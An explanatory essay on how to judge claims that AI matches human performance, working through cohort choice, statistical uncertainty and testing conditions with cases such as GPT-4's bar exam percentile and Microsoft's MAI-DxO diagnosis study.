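# When Test Scores Show That AI Matches Human Performance

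## What does a claim that AI matches people assert?

Companies, researchers and journalists often make claims such as "the model performs at the level of a human expert", and the evidence is usually a test score. The test may be an exam for people, such as the bar exam that US law graduates sit before they can practise, or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Somebody gives the test to the AI, finds a human score to compare with the result, and reports a match.

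A claim that AI matches people is hard to check because it leaves out so much. A reader would need to know which system took the test and with what settings (how long it could reason, whether it could search the web, how many attempts it had). They would also need to know which people supplied the human score, which test they took, what conditions the people and the system worked under, and how large a difference still counts as a match.

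The "human" score in such a claim may come from people with access to AI tools, or it may be an assumption. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working AI agents for a business user, compares its own agent with two people per task. Those people could use Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. The agent trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks, yet neither side was consistently ahead, and a headline writer could report either fact. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) assumes a human baseline of 100% for a set of office tasks and for household robotics, because people do such tasks routinely.

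Many benchmark papers give no human score for comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) checked 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance, which indicates whether a difference is larger than chance would readily produce.

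Some claims are explicitly limited. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which introduces a benchmark of very hard academic questions, states that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and cutting-edge scientific knowledge". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes this line as an example of overselling and argues that the people who make such claims profit from them. A profit motive is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence about the score. A simpler objection is that "expert-level" doesn't specify which experts.

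### Five claims from one score

The example here is an invented licensing exam with 100 items, each a single question or task. A form is one version of an exam. Examiners write each new form to the same specification but with different items, so that nobody can pass by using last year's answers. A candidate's raw score is the number or share of items they get right. Because forms differ in difficulty, testing organisations usually report a scaled score, which is a raw score converted so that it means the same on every form. The conversion depends on equating, a statistical adjustment for those differences. The invented exam has only one form, so raw scores are enough.

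The pass mark is 60. Ten people sit the exam and score 30, 38, 55, 74, 76, 78, 80, 82, 83 and 84. The AI scores 68. Here are five claims someone might now make.

1. The AI passed. This is true. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, list pass/fail as a type of score in its own right, one that puts a category in place of a number. A candidate with 60 and a candidate with 84 get the same result.
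2. The AI reached a certain percentile. A score's percentile is the percentage of the reference cohort who scored lower, and the reference cohort is the group of people who serve as the comparison. Three of the ten scored below 68, so the AI is at the 30th percentile. "Above the 25th percentile" is true and "above the 50th" is false.
3. The AI equalled the group's mean. The ten scores add up to 680, the mean is 68, and the claim is exactly true.
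4. The AI beat most individuals. This is false, since seven of the ten did better. Three very low scores drag the mean down to a point where hardly anyone is.
5. The AI can do the work that the exam stands for. Nothing in these numbers settles it.

So with 68 correct answers, the AI matches the average candidate but does worse than most candidates. Loose use of the word "superhuman" adds to the confusion. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers call a model "superhuman" on a benchmark when it exceeds average human accuracy. On the invented exam, a model that scored 69 would be called superhuman even though seven out of ten people scored higher.

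Real results can also match people's on one measure and differ on another. *ALE-Bench* (2025) ran AI models on programming-contest problems and worked out the contest rating each would have earned. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, now an old model, had a rating between 2050 and 2150, but its average performance ranked relatively low, and its results were spread differently from those of people in that range. The rating formula rewards high scores without penalising low ones, so *ALE-Bench* concludes that it tends to overstate AI performance.

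The percentile also has a weakness, because it depends on the cohort. If we leave out the three candidates who failed the invented exam, the AI drops from the 30th percentile to the bottom without changing an answer. The argument over the bar-exam percentile of OpenAI's GPT-4 is likewise about the choice of cohort. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose always using the whole world's population as the cohort. If a share *p* of all people would succeed at an item, they place it at level −log(*p*), with the logarithm taken to some base *B*. With base ten, an item that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. "Human level" would then mean a position in the full human range. Nobody has tested the whole world, so a language model has to estimate *p* from the results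 of smaller groups.

The claim about work differs in kind from the other four, and exam designers are wary of it. Kane (2009), then director of research at the organisation behind much of US bar examining, wrote that a bar exam certifies basic competence and does not predict how well a candidate will practise. A low score is a warning, because a lawyer who doesn't know contract law will put clients at risk, but a high score doesn't show that someone will practise well. Prediction is hard to test because success in legal practice is hard to define and harder to measure fairly. People who fail the exam never get to practise, so the most useful comparison group doesn't exist. Licensing authorities also require human candidates to complete a course of education and provide evidence of good character, so an AI that passes the exam has met only one of several requirements.

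### How much of a score is luck

The ten human scores vary widely around their mean. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, which is about 20 points here. Calculating it means squaring each person's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of people, and taking the square root.

If the ten candidates stand for a whole profession, their mean is only an estimate. Another ten people would give a different mean, so the AI's exact tie with this one is partly due to chance. The standard error measures how much the mean typically varies between samples. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, and here it is 6.3 points. A 95% confidence interval uses the standard error to calculate a range, with a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For the human mean, that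 range is roughly 54 to 82.

The AI's score of 68 is also uncertain because the 100 items are a sample too. If examiners drew them at random from a large pool, the standard error of a share *p* correct out of *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 0.68 and 100 items, that is 4.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 59 to 77. The lower end is below the cut-off, so although the AI passed this form of the test, it might not pass the next.

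*New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak.

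Test theory for people has long used the same idea. Lee and Harris describe a candidate's true score as the average over repeated testing on parallel forms, and measurement error as the difference between that average and the score on a given day. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of that difference. The investigator chooses what counts as a repetition. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as consistency across occasions, editions of the test, or raters. Consistency does not guarantee that a test measures the right thing, which Kane illustrates with a stopped watch that gives the same reading whatever the time.

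The same AI model can also answer the same question differently on two runs. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early in a long solution can lead to a different final answer. Operators can remove most of this variation by making the software always pick the most probable token, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the pick when two tokens are almost equally probable.

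Someone who plans to rely on a model would want to know whether it consistently fails certain questions or occasionally fails any of them, but an average score doesn't show this. NIST describes two tasks on which a set of models scored roughly 83%: word problems about small tables, and judgements on whether a logical argument is valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table problems varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from one question to the next. At the extremes, a score of 83% could mean that a model always gets 83 questions in a hundred right and always misses the other 17, or that it has an 83% chance of getting each question right.

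### From answers to ability

Specialists in testing have a standard way to lay out the steps between a candidate's answers and a claim about the candidate. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats the interpretation of a score as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) describes Kane's four links as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. The decision link concerns what to do with the result, such as whether to license a candidate, and goes beyond a claim that AI matches people. That claim needs an additional link after generalization, a comparison between the AI's performance and people's.

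Scoring is the step that turns answers into a score. Marking errors can make the score wrong, as when the answer key contains a mistake or a grading program rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format. The objection that a test for people measures nothing at all in an AI also applies here because, if it is right, the score has no meaning for later steps to rely on.

Generalization is the step from that score to the system's expected score on similar items. This step can fail because of chance in the choice of items and in the runs, or because of contamination, which is a model's exposure to the items or their answers before the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are jointly sufficient for the step to hold: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough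 of them. Its main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition. When researchers built a new test set by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images. A stable ranking is enough for choosing between models. But a claim that AI matches people compares a model's absolute score with a human one, so a drop of that size could undo a match unless people also found the new images harder.

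The comparison is between the AI's expected score and a human score, which is also subject to errors in scoring and generalization. It can produce a false match if the human cohort is unsuitable, the conditions are unequal, the test forms differ in difficulty, or the scores are imprecise. On the invented exam, the AI's score equals the human mean, but if the two standard errors of 4.7 and 6.3 points are independent, they combine to √(4.7² + 6.3²), or 7.9 points. The data are therefore compatible with a true gap of up to about 15 points in either direction. This result can be called a match only if the largest difference that counts as one was fixed beforehand.

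Extrapolation is the inference from performance on a test to ability outside it. It can fail if the test omits part of the work, or if the AI succeeds by a method that works only on the test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the same correct answers fit many descriptions of what a model can do. A model that does well on legal questions with the relevant text supplied may have "general legal reasoning", or it may only be good at legal questions when given the text. More questions of the same type won't show which description is right, but asking for a memo that needs live research and current law might. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the cautious reading by default, treating parity in one domain as direct evidence of a specialised competence under well-defined conditions.

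The links in Kane's chain can hold or fail separately. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, audited its own benchmark data against each link. Scoring failed, because six of the nine benchmark anchors it could test worked differently for models from different release years. The audit did not establish generalization. Extrapolation held, because estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models and tracked two outside criteria. Presumably a broad trend can survive distortions that would invalidate a comparison on any one benchmark. A claim that AI matches people usually rests on one benchmark, so it lacks this protection.

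Good grounds for each of two inferences do not guarantee good grounds for chaining them, which Reynolds writes as Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁). Suppose one study shows that a model answers legal questions well about text it is given, and another shows that lawyers produce sound memos when they review drafts from a research tool built on that model. Both findings can be right, but the first doesn't support the second, because the system, the task and the outcome have all changed. Vendors of legal research tools made this kind of jump when they relied on how they had built their products to advertise them as free of hallucinations, meaning made-up facts or sources. Magesh and colleagues then tested the tools and measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

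## Which people is the AI compared with?

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4, then its most capable model, and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". Newspapers and law professors repeated the figure. People then argued about which test takers OpenAI meant, though hardly anyone disputed that GPT-4 had passed.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

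The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use. It is worth 400 points, half from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work: six essays and two longer tasks in which candidates draft a legal document from supplied materials. ("Essays" below means all the written work.) Each state sets its own pass mark, most often 270.

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 took the whole exam and got 75.7% of the multiple-choice items right. OpenAI reported a total of 298 points, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the essays. The final paper gives 157 for multiple choice and 297 in total, a difference too small to matter here.

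OpenAI called its exam percentiles conservative. It explained where most of them came from, but Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no explanation for the bar exam percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and his co-authors, which said that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. The chart came from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar bar exam until it switched to the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

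February is an odd month to choose because most law graduates sit the exam in July, soon after they finish their degree, and many of the people who sit it in February failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Indiana's *archived bar exam passage stats* show the same pattern in 2024, when 107 of 182 candidates were repeaters in February, compared with 80 of 466 in July. Repeaters do much worse. In Indiana's July sitting, 29% of them passed, compared with 82% of first-timers. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 is far above the February median but only moderately above the July median, at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

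The July exam has repeaters too. Martínez cites an estimate that they make up about 23% of candidates nationally and score 16 points below first-timers on the multiple-choice half. He wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-timers alone, and then with the first-timers who passed, since only those who pass can become lawyers. No chart existed for either group, so he had to estimate their scores.

### From a score to a percentile

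The calculation needs a mean, a standard deviation and an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The official mean for first-timers on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. Martínez took the standard deviation from the published scores of all July candidates, assuming that first-timers' scores are equally spread out. The percentiles he reports imply a standard deviation of about 17.6. He also assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, in which the mean and standard deviation determine the share of people below any score.

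GPT-4's score of 158 is then (158 − 143.8)/17.6 = 0.81 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 79th percentile in a normal distribution. Examiners convert essay marks to the same scale as the multiple-choice scores, so Martínez used the same mean and standard deviation for the essays. GPT-4's essay score of 140 is (140 − 143.8)/17.6 = −0.22, or about the 42nd percentile, below the average first-time test-taker.

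The mean for the whole exam is 143.8 + 143.8 = 287.6. Martínez worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. It equals (*x* − μ)/*z*, where *x* is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and *z* is the point on the standard bell curve below which the failing share lies. With that standard deviation, a score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

By Martínez's figures, 31 of every 100 first-timers scored below the passing score of 270, so 69 passed. Of the same 100, 62 scored below GPT-4's 298. Since 31 of those 62 failed, GPT-4 scored higher than the other 31, or 45% of the 69 who passed. Martínez's results section gives the 45th percentile, but his abstract gives the 48th. His percentile table lists 48 for a score of 300, so the abstract probably used the rounded score.

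| Reference cohort | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois chart) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois chart) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers (estimated) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed (estimated) | 45th (48th in the abstract) | 69th | 15th |

Martínez defends his assumption that scores follow a bell curve on the grounds that standardised tests aim for one and that official plots of multiple-choice scores look roughly like one. An earlier version of his analysis, which took the spread from Illinois data, gave similar answers. His estimate that GPT-4's essays fall at the 15th percentile is less reliable, because he treated everybody with an essay score below 135 as having failed the whole exam. He admits this is implausible, though he expects the errors on the two halves of the exam to balance out.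 But Katz and colleagues point out that the exam generally has no minimum for each part, so some candidates pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice scores. Wrongly leaving these candidates out of the comparison makes GPT-4's essays look worse, so the true figure is probably a bit above the 15th percentile, though still low.

People who repeat a percentile can easily misstate which group it refers to. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported the correction but said that GPT-4's essays placed in the 15th percentile among first-time test takers. That figure actually compares GPT-4 with people who passed. The Bar Examiner, the examiners' own magazine, also warns that its tables by state count people as first-timers if they are new to that state, even if they have failed the exam in another.

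The group who passed also differs from practising lawyers. They sat the exam after months of study, so their scores are weak evidence of how a lawyer with ten years in practice would do on it. Candidates also have little professional reason to score far above the pass mark, as Martínez notes. Those who stop revising once a pass looks safe score lower than they could have, which raises GPT-4's percentile.

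### Is the score itself right?

The comparisons so far take the score of 298 as given. Martínez checked the multiple-choice half by running it 50 times with the original prompts, the instructions that accompany each item. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. With a new prompt that said only "Please answer the following question", it scored 70.9%. With another that explained the task in detail and included sample items with worked answers, it scored 79.5%. Those results correspond to scaled scores of roughly 150 and 164, or the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-timers. On this half of the exam, changing the prompt therefore moved GPT-4 by 23 percentile points, while switching the comparison from all July candidates to those who passed moved it by 17. A percentile needs to be reported with both the prompt and the cohort.

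Martínez could not check the essay half in the same way, because its score depends on who marked it. Official markers get a detailed guide for each question and training in how to apply it. Before they start, they mark the same 30 essays blind and compare results until they agree on what each mark means. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked GPT-4's essays. They had no official guide or training as bar examiners, and they knew that GPT-4 had written the essays. As a standard they used a set of good answers by real candidates, but nobody has published the marks those answers received. Martínez calculates that if the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th.

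Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce official marking, but say that they marked conservatively and that other colleagues who looked at samples gave the same marks or higher. They also argue that the pass doesn't depend on fine judgements about essays, and the arithmetic supports this. With 157 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed only 113 from the essays to reach 270. Even if its essay score was 27 points too high, which would mean a true score at about the 4th percentile of first-time test takers, it would still have passed. Martínez agrees that the marking would have to be wildly wrong to overturn the pass.

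The defence of the percentile is weaker. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative. They said they had thrown out some high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which by anecdotal accounts set law students back. Neither point addresses the February repeaters. The 90th percentile on the July chart is 320, so GPT-4's 298 would reach it only if July candidates had scored 22 points lower.

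### Choosing the cohort

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Lawyers are the right group for testing whether an AI can do a lawyer's work, but a strange choice for a claim about general mental ability. In practice, researchers often use whoever is available. Romero and colleagues complain that human baselines in AI research tend to come from graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online).

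Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, and they may be a reasonable stand-in for the public on tasks that need no training. But someone who earns the same for a careless answer as for a careful one has little reason to try hard, and a low human score then reflects how the workers were paid more than how well people can do the task.

Students who sit a real exam have prepared for it and have every reason to try. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* used this kind of cohort for the written German medical licensing exam. GPT-4 got 85% of the items right, and the students averaged 76%. This supports a claim about how GPT-4 compares with medical students at the end of their training. It doesn't give GPT-4's percentile among them, because the standard deviation reported with the students' average, 18 points, appears to describe how much the success rate varied between items rather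 than between students.

It also matters where students' answers come from. Katz and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat the average student in five of the bar exam's seven subjects, but the subject averages came from an online practice platform. Students who are practising may look things up, guess or give up halfway, and some will know much more by the day of the exam.

Licensed professionals and other experts are the natural comparison group for claims about skilled work, but an expert score may not describe what any one expert can do. Romero and colleagues report that on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, experts answering questions in their own fields averaged about 70%, while leading models of the time scored 85% to 88%. The 70% combines results from specialists in different fields, and a chemist would do much worse on the physics questions. A model that scores 70% on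 the whole set has therefore matched a panel of specialists, which is more than any one of them could do, but it may still be worse than the chemists at chemistry.

A claim that AI has overtaken everybody requires a comparison with top performers, who are hard to sample. The best score in a group depends on how many people are in it. If researchers draw ten people at random from a profession, the chance that at least one is in its top 1% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. With a hundred people, it is 63%. "Better than the best human we tested" is therefore a much weaker claim when the researchers tested ten people than when they tested a hundred, even if they chose the ten fairly.

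The general public is at the other end of the range. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a standard cohort of this kind for assessing artificial general intelligence, by which they mean roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They divide those abilities into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would give the same tasks to the AI and a large sample of people under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

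The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample to see the full range of human ability. They exclude children and people with less schooling because the real-world situations they care about require knowledge that people usually gain by adulthood and through formal education.

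Fixing the cohort in advance prevents anyone from choosing a flattering one afterwards. But this cohort would be useless for an exam like the bar, since most adults have never studied law and would do little better than guess. An AI could beat 99% of them and still be worse than nearly every lawyer. This problem is smaller for the general faculties that the proposal covers. The schooling rule also has a problem, because nearly all young adults finish upper secondary school in some countries and only a minority do in others, so it would select an ordinary group in one place and a privileged one in another.

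A system that scores above the human median on each of ten faculties may beat a different half of the sample each time. This is a problem for Burnell and colleagues' claim that such a system matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would score below the median on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the share that the system beats on all ten would be larger than that, though still below half. Most people would also fail to score above the median on every faculty, which makes this a demanding standard for "typical human" performance.

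### Small and selected samples

A small sample makes a percentile uncertain, just as it does a mean. On the invented exam, the AI was at the 30th percentile because three of the ten candidates scored below it. If the ten are a random sample from a profession, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the profession below the AI runs from about 7% to 65%, so the AI could be near the bottom or above the middle. If 30 out of 100 candidates had scored below it, the interval would be 21% to 40%.

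A larger sample doesn't help if the wrong people are in it. Suppose that first-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam and repeaters average 127.8. If 23% of July candidates are repeaters, the July mean is 0.77 × 143.8 + 0.23 × 127.8 = 140.1. If 60% of February candidates are repeaters, the February mean is 134.2. An AI that scored 137 would be below average in July and above average in February. Testing more February candidates would give a more precise February mean, which would still be too low for a comparison with July candidates.

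When researchers know who is in the sample, they can correct for this. In the example, they would calculate the February means for first-timers and repeaters separately and then combine them in July's proportions, which turns 134.2 back into 140.1. Statisticians call this post-stratification. It works only if February's first-timers and repeaters are as able as July's, and only for characteristics that somebody recorded. ReliabilityBench, a benchmark with human results from 189 residents of the US and the UK, doesn't record which participant had which background, so nobody can reweight the results by background. Reweighting also can't recover a group that is missing from the sample.

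### Estimating how the whole world would do

The scale that Romero and colleagues propose requires the share of all people who would get an item right, but most samples leave out most of the world's population. To estimate that share, they give a language model the item, the success rate among the people who took the test, and a description of those people. The model then predicts the rate for everyone, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. In one of their examples, 19% of the 15-year-olds who took PISA, an international school test, could calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his stride. From this, the model estimates what percentage of all living people could.

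Nobody knows the right answer, so the researchers tested the method on an easier problem with a known answer. They gave five models the success rate of a subgroup, such as men or the pupils in one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample.

On ICAR, a public-domain reasoning test, the predictions were off by 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Using the subgroup's own rate without adjustment was off by 6.8 points, so the models improved the estimate. On PISA, the errors were 8.7 to 11.2 points. On TIMSS, an international maths and science test, they were 12.1 to 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 without adjustment, and three of the five models made the estimate worse. All five models' predictions also tracked item difficulty less closely than the unadjusted rates did, with correlations to the true rates of 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83.

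On TIMSS, the correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster of mostly Western and English-speaking countries. It was about 0.02, or essentially none, for a second cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method gets predictably worse with cultural distance rather than failing at random. They may be right, but the method is meant to estimate how the whole world would do, and most people live outside the first cluster.

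Estimating results for the whole world is also harder than the task in the test, where the subgroup was always part of the group the model had to predict. About three-quarters of the people in ICAR's original sample lived in the United States, and most were students. To get from that sample to the world, a model has to estimate how infants, the very old and people who never went to school would do, and the test can't check those estimates. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world were on average 17 points away from the rates in the sample, and Grok 3's were 34 points away, so the two models' estimates must differ by about 17 points or more on average.

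Errors of a few percentage points distort an item's level most when the item is hard, and hard items are the ones that matter for claims about experts. With a base of ten, an item that half of all people can do is at level 0.30. Overestimating that share by four points lowers the level only to 0.27. For an item that 1% of people can do, the same error raises the share to 5% and lowers the level from 2 to 1.3. Estimates with an average error of three or four points are accurate for school-level questions, but they are too imprecise to distinguish an item that one person in a hundred can do from an item that one in a thousand can do.

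The more basic objection is that a language model now produces part of the human side of the comparison. Romero and colleagues reply that a scale can start from any agreed reference, as the metre did, as long as everyone is measured consistently afterwards. This justifies the choice of unit, but agreement can't make a claim about people, such as "one person in a hundred can do this", true. If the model overestimates how hard an item is for people, every AI that solves the item will look more impressive than it should.

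## Were the AI and the people tested and marked alike?

Even a well-chosen group of people gives a misleading human score if they take the test under different conditions from the AI. Microsoft tested physicians on medical diagnosis both with and without reference materials, and its research shows how much such differences can matter.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each exercise starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full report supplies only the answers and test results that the physician or AI requests. If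 the report has no result for a test, the model invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, prompts a single language model to play five doctors with different jobs, such as ranking the likely diagnoses, choosing tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis. Using OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of the cases correctly, depending on its settings. Twenty-one generalist physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9%. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement, called the AI's rate "more than four times higher" than the physicians'.

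Those physicians couldn't use search engines, language models or any other outside source. The ban was sensible because the original cases are online and a search might turn up the answer. But a doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced Microsoft's study of the system, published in the journal Science in October 2026. This time the AI got 83% of the hard cases right. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that generalists who could consult reference materials scored 36%. A Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), adds that this group used textbooks and internet searches, and that physicians without references scored 22%. On more typical cases,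 from US emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The 22% is close to the 19.9% from 2025, so the references probably explain most of the rise to 36%. With them, the AI was 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians, down from nearly four times. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) accordingly reported that the tool was "more than twice as accurate", whereas the 2025 announcement had claimed more than four times. The AI's lead of 47 percentage points is still very large, and the true gap is larger if any physicians found the published cases through their searches.

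### Time, tools and effort

Time limits usually favour the AI, which reads and writes much faster than a person, although a tight cap on how long a model can reason would favour people. In the 2025 study, physicians could take as long as they liked over each case, but the researchers also asked them to complete as many as possible during the study period. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, whereas a doctor with a real patient this puzzling might think about the case for days.

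Tools and reference materials favour whichever side has them. In the 2025 exercises, neither the physicians nor the AI could search the web, and the AI could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. A ban on references still puts physicians at a greater disadvantage, because a language model has learned from a great deal of medical text in training. Whether that makes the ban unfair depends on the claim. If the claim is about what each side knows unaided, the ban is fair, because the model's memory is part of its ability, just as a doctor's is.

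Medical tests are a resource too, and the AI could have gained an advantage by ordering more of them. On its own, o3 ordered enough to bring the average cost to $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. But MAI-DxO with a budget got 79.9% right at a cost of about $2,400 per case, so extra spending doesn't explain its lead. When a condition is unequal, a second run that matches it can show whether the result still holds.

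Practice can favour either side. Candidates for a professional exam prepare for months, while researchers may give a model the exam with no preparation beyond its general training. In the Microsoft study, the AI had the advantage. The developers could refine MAI-DxO on 248 older cases, where they could see which of its answers were right, before testing it on the 56 most recent ones. The physicians worked only on those 56 and never learned whether a diagnosis was correct, so they couldn't adjust to the marking.

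Low pay and low stakes favour the AI because people may not try as hard. This applies to professionals as well as crowd workers. A physician, for example, may make less effort for a simulated patient than for a real one. A bonus for correct answers can help, as long as it doesn't also reward rushing.

The format of the questions also matters. In another Science study, from April 2026, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that the AI used text alone, while clinicians also have to deal with images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A text-only test favours the AI because it leaves out information that doctors are trained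 to use, while an exam full of diagrams would favour people over a text-only model.

### Instructions and repeated attempts

Detailed instructions favour the side that gets them. On the Microsoft cases, o3 got 78.6% right with a short, plain prompt and 81.9% with MAI-DxO's five roles and no budget limit. The average gain across models from several companies was 11 points. GPT-4's bar exam score also changed with its prompt. People need good instructions too. A physician who doesn't know how specific a diagnosis has to be may lose a mark for an answer that a colleague would accept.

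Extra attempts favour whoever gets them, which is usually the AI because running a model again costs little. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each item right on each independent run. If researchers run it five times and count an item as correct when any run matches the answer key, the model will score about 97% on average (1 − 0.5⁵). Someone who uses the model on a new problem has no answer key, so they can't pick out the right run this way.

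A system that chooses among its own answers without seeing the key is a different case. MAI-DxO's best score, 85.5%, came from several independent runs and a final step that selected one diagnosis. Anyone could use such a system, so the score does measure what it can do. But each physician worked alone and gave one answer. A closer human equivalent would be several physicians who reach their own diagnoses and then agree on one. In their headline result, King and Nori compared the AI's best configuration with the average physician, although the best physician scored 41%.

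The sets of cases also differed, with the AI scored on all 304 and the physicians on only the latest 56. This did not help the AI, which tended to do better on those 56.

### Matching the number of turns

When the test is a conversation, another condition is how many turns each side gets. *MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 simulated patients, built from questions posted on a Reddit forum where clinicians reply. A language model plays each patient, who has concerns they don't volunteer, such as a fear of side effects or worry about the cost. The clinician has to draw out these concerns in one task, and in the other has to address the patient's main concern while steering the patient towards a treatment plan.

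The researchers recruited 159 clinicians, whose conversations averaged 8.2 turns. They tested five models with a limit of eight turns and again with a limit of 20. In the first task with the 20-turn limit, the models could stop early, and averaged between 11.7 and 19.4 turns.

| | Concerns revealed, 8 turns | Concerns revealed, up to 20 | Main concern addressed, 8 turns | Main concern addressed, up to 20 |
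|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (8.2 turns on average) | 55.8% | – | 42.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 54.2% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 25.2% | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Doctor-R1 | 34.8% | 76.2% | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| OpenBioLLM | 52.0% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.1% | 93.4% | 3.0% | 7.3% |

With eight turns, the clinicians beat every model on both tasks. With up to 20, three of the models revealed far more concerns than the clinicians did, and Doctor-R1, a model trained for medical consultations, tied with the clinicians at addressing the main concern. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that clinicians are better or the claim that AI matches them, depending on the number of turns.

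The eight-turn comparison is closer to equal conditions, but clinicians averaged 8.2 turns, so some went past eight, presumably when a patient needed it, while the models had to stop. A stricter comparison would give both sides the same limit and let both decide when to finish. For a clinic, the longer setting might be the relevant one, if patients would tolerate a conversation of that length.

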